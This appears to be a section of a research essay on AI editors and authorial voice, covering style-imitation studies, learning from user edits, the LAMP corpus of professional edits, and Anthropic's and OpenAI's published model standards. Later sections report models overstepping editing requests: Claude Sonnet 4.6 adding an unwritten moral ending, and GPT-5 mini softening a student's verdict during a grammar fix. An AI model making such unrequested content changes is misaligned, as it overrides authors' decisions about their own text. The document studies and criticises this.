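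The remaining distance from the authors' own style may be smaller than it looks. Participants did different tasks when writing alone than when editing, and a person's wedding vows may not sound much like their apology. They also invented the details and never sent the letters, so they had less reason to get every sentence right. When asked how they would like to work in future when style matters, 58 of the 81 chose editing a model's draft, 20 chose writing alone, and three chose using the draft as it was.

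Unlike these participants, an author who asks a model to edit an existing draft still has the original wording. Copying a few corrections into that draft is probably easier than restoring the author's voice in the model's version.

### Learning an author's style from samples

A model that had read an author's other work might recognize which odd phrases were typical of that author. Researchers have mostly tested a harder task, writing something new in the author's style.

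*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) studied 100 people whose Amazon reviews were consistent in style. The researchers divided each person's six reviews into two groups, showed a model one group and asked it for a new review in the same style. An imitation succeeded if a program that compares writing styles placed it close enough to the originals to count as the same person's work. The researchers set the limit at the distance that best separated pairs of real texts by the same author from pairs by different authors.

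| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Detailed advice about what to imitate made little difference to most of the models. Authors with a consistent style were easier to imitate, but a distinctive style did not reliably help or hurt. An earlier test, *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), also used a few samples per author. According to Gupta and Ishihara's summary, models did better with news articles and emails than with forum posts and blogs, where personal style is less regular.

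Gemini's success came largely from copying. With the simpler prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, while the two groups of reviews by the same people shared only 58. Telling Gemini not to copy reduced the matches only to 690. In one imitation, it changed the reviewer's "before I had bought the Proctor-Silex" to "before I had bought the off-brand torture device" and left the rest of the sentence unchanged.

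This is close to caricature, which exaggerates a few conspicuous habits until they stand for the whole person. People do repeat themselves, and most of the other models reused the authors' phrases less than the authors did. But someone who once wrote a memorable sentence about a kitchen appliance would not put it in every review. An editor that learned style this way could add an author's old catchphrases to a new draft, giving it a superficial resemblance to the author's writing but making it less like what the author would write.

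A system can also learn from the changes a person makes to its output. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes PRELUDE, a test that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024. A model writes summaries and emails, observes how a user revises them, and adapts later texts so the user has less to change. The most successful version retrieved examples from similar tasks and inferred the user's preferences before it wrote.

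Most methods of this kind store a user's preferences as a short description. CIPHER infers the description from edits, and PROSE infers it from writing samples (*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, 2026). The preferences in one test of email writing were alliteration, a formal tone, intense emotion and second-person narration. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), the "users" were language models that edited according to preset lists of preferences, such as being structured and getting straight to the point.

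These tests show whether a system can discover a preference that somebody has already put into words. Few authors could describe their voice that way, and a description of a voice can lead an editor to exaggerate it. If the system summarized the writer of the kettle sentence as someone who gives moods to household objects, the editor might give moods to other objects where the piece didn't need them.

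Another limitation of learning from edits is that people correct only what they notice. After participants edited o4-mini's drafts, the texts still had clear traces of its style. A system learning from those edits could have treated the traces as something the participants liked.

Developers could also train a separate copy of a model on one author's writing. Gupta and Ishihara cite earlier studies in which this worked well for personalized text, though it takes more effort than adding samples to a prompt.

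The draft is already in the author's voice, however, so an editor does not need to imitate it. Samples might be more useful as evidence of which words are deliberate. If the author's earlier stories describe a boiler as petulant, "sulked" is unlikely to be a mistake when a boiler does it in the draft. None of these tests measured whether samples make an editor change less of a draft.

### Training on professional edits

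A deeper remedy is to change what training rewards. In ordinary preference optimization, raters often compare two answers that differ in almost every sentence. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a model learns little from these comparisons when both answers have the same faults. They propose pairing a text with an edited version of itself, so that the two differ only where the editor saw a problem. Typicality bias should also have less effect on such pairs, since most of the wording is identical. Meta used a similar method to train Llama 3.1.

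To collect such pairs, they built a corpus called LAMP. They took paragraphs from published fiction and creative nonfiction, turned each into a writing instruction, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 70B respond to it. Then 18 professional writers edited the 1,057 resulting paragraphs, making 8,035 edits, between seven and eight per paragraph. The problems they corrected fell into seven categories, including cliché and unnecessary exposition. The study found no clear difference in quality between the three models.

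The researchers also gave models examples of these edits and asked them to find and rewrite weak passages. Experts generally ranked the paragraphs edited by writers first, those edited by models second, and the unedited ones last. So a model can learn something useful from professional editing, at least for repairing model-written prose.

An editor trained only on LAMP pairs may not learn to keep an author's words, because the edited version ranks above the original in every pair. It could learn that editing always improves a text. To learn restraint, it also needs pairs in which the original ranks higher. Authors produce these whenever they reject a tracked change. For example, an author who restores "sulked" has ranked it above "simmered".

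Work on grammatical correction suggests that models can be trained not to overcorrect. In 2025, Liang and colleagues developed *edit-wise preference optimization*, which rewards a model for individual edits instead of whole texts. Goto and colleagues found that their voting method did not improve a model trained this way, and they attribute this to the model having already learned not to overcorrect.

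Professional editors also have their own standards, which an author may not share. About 80% of the source paragraphs in LAMP were literary fiction, and the professional writers who edited them routinely removed clichés. But some participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* deliberately added familiar sentences such as "She will forever be a part of our lives". A reward based on literary editing would teach a model to cut that sentence from a eulogy, even if the mourner chose it.

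### What developers want their models to do

Developers also publish general standards that apply to editing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It states that Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". In one of its examples, a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would be too liberal a reading.

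Askell and colleagues also want Claude to follow standards that users hold but don't mention, and to respect users' right to decide about their own affairs. In their programming example, Claude is asked to fix one bug and notices others, which it should point out but not necessarily fix. An editor following the same principle would correct the spelling, but would only comment on the sulking kettle and let the author decide whether to keep the verb.

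Claude's measured behavior falls short of this. Van Nuenen tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 less than two months after Anthropic published the constitution. Even when he asked it to preserve the author's voice, Claude ended one story with a reflection on kindness that the author had not written. Nobody had asked for that change to the content. His plain request to "improve" a story is a less clear case, because improving a story can involve more than its flow. In the constitution's preface, Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may not always match the document.

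The first version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, told models to be as helpful as possible "without overstepping", according to *Introducing the Model Spec*. The *Model Spec* (2025) listed misunderstanding the task as a risk and gave the example of an assistant that is asked to clean up a user's desktop and starts deleting things. A model asked to clean up a paragraph can make the same kind of mistake.

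OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. According to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), it now has five main values, beginning with "faithfulness to human intent". OpenAI also added guidance on personalization, revised its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. The notes don't mention editing, but an unrequested change to an author's wording is a side effect in the ordinary sense. A model that reported every such change would give the author a form of tracked changes.

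GPT-5 mini's edit of the essay on self-driving cars would fail either company's standard, because the student's request was to revise for grammar and the edit softened the student's verdict. But GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 both came out before OpenAI revised its standard, so their edits can't show whether the new wording has made OpenAI's models more careful with an author's text.
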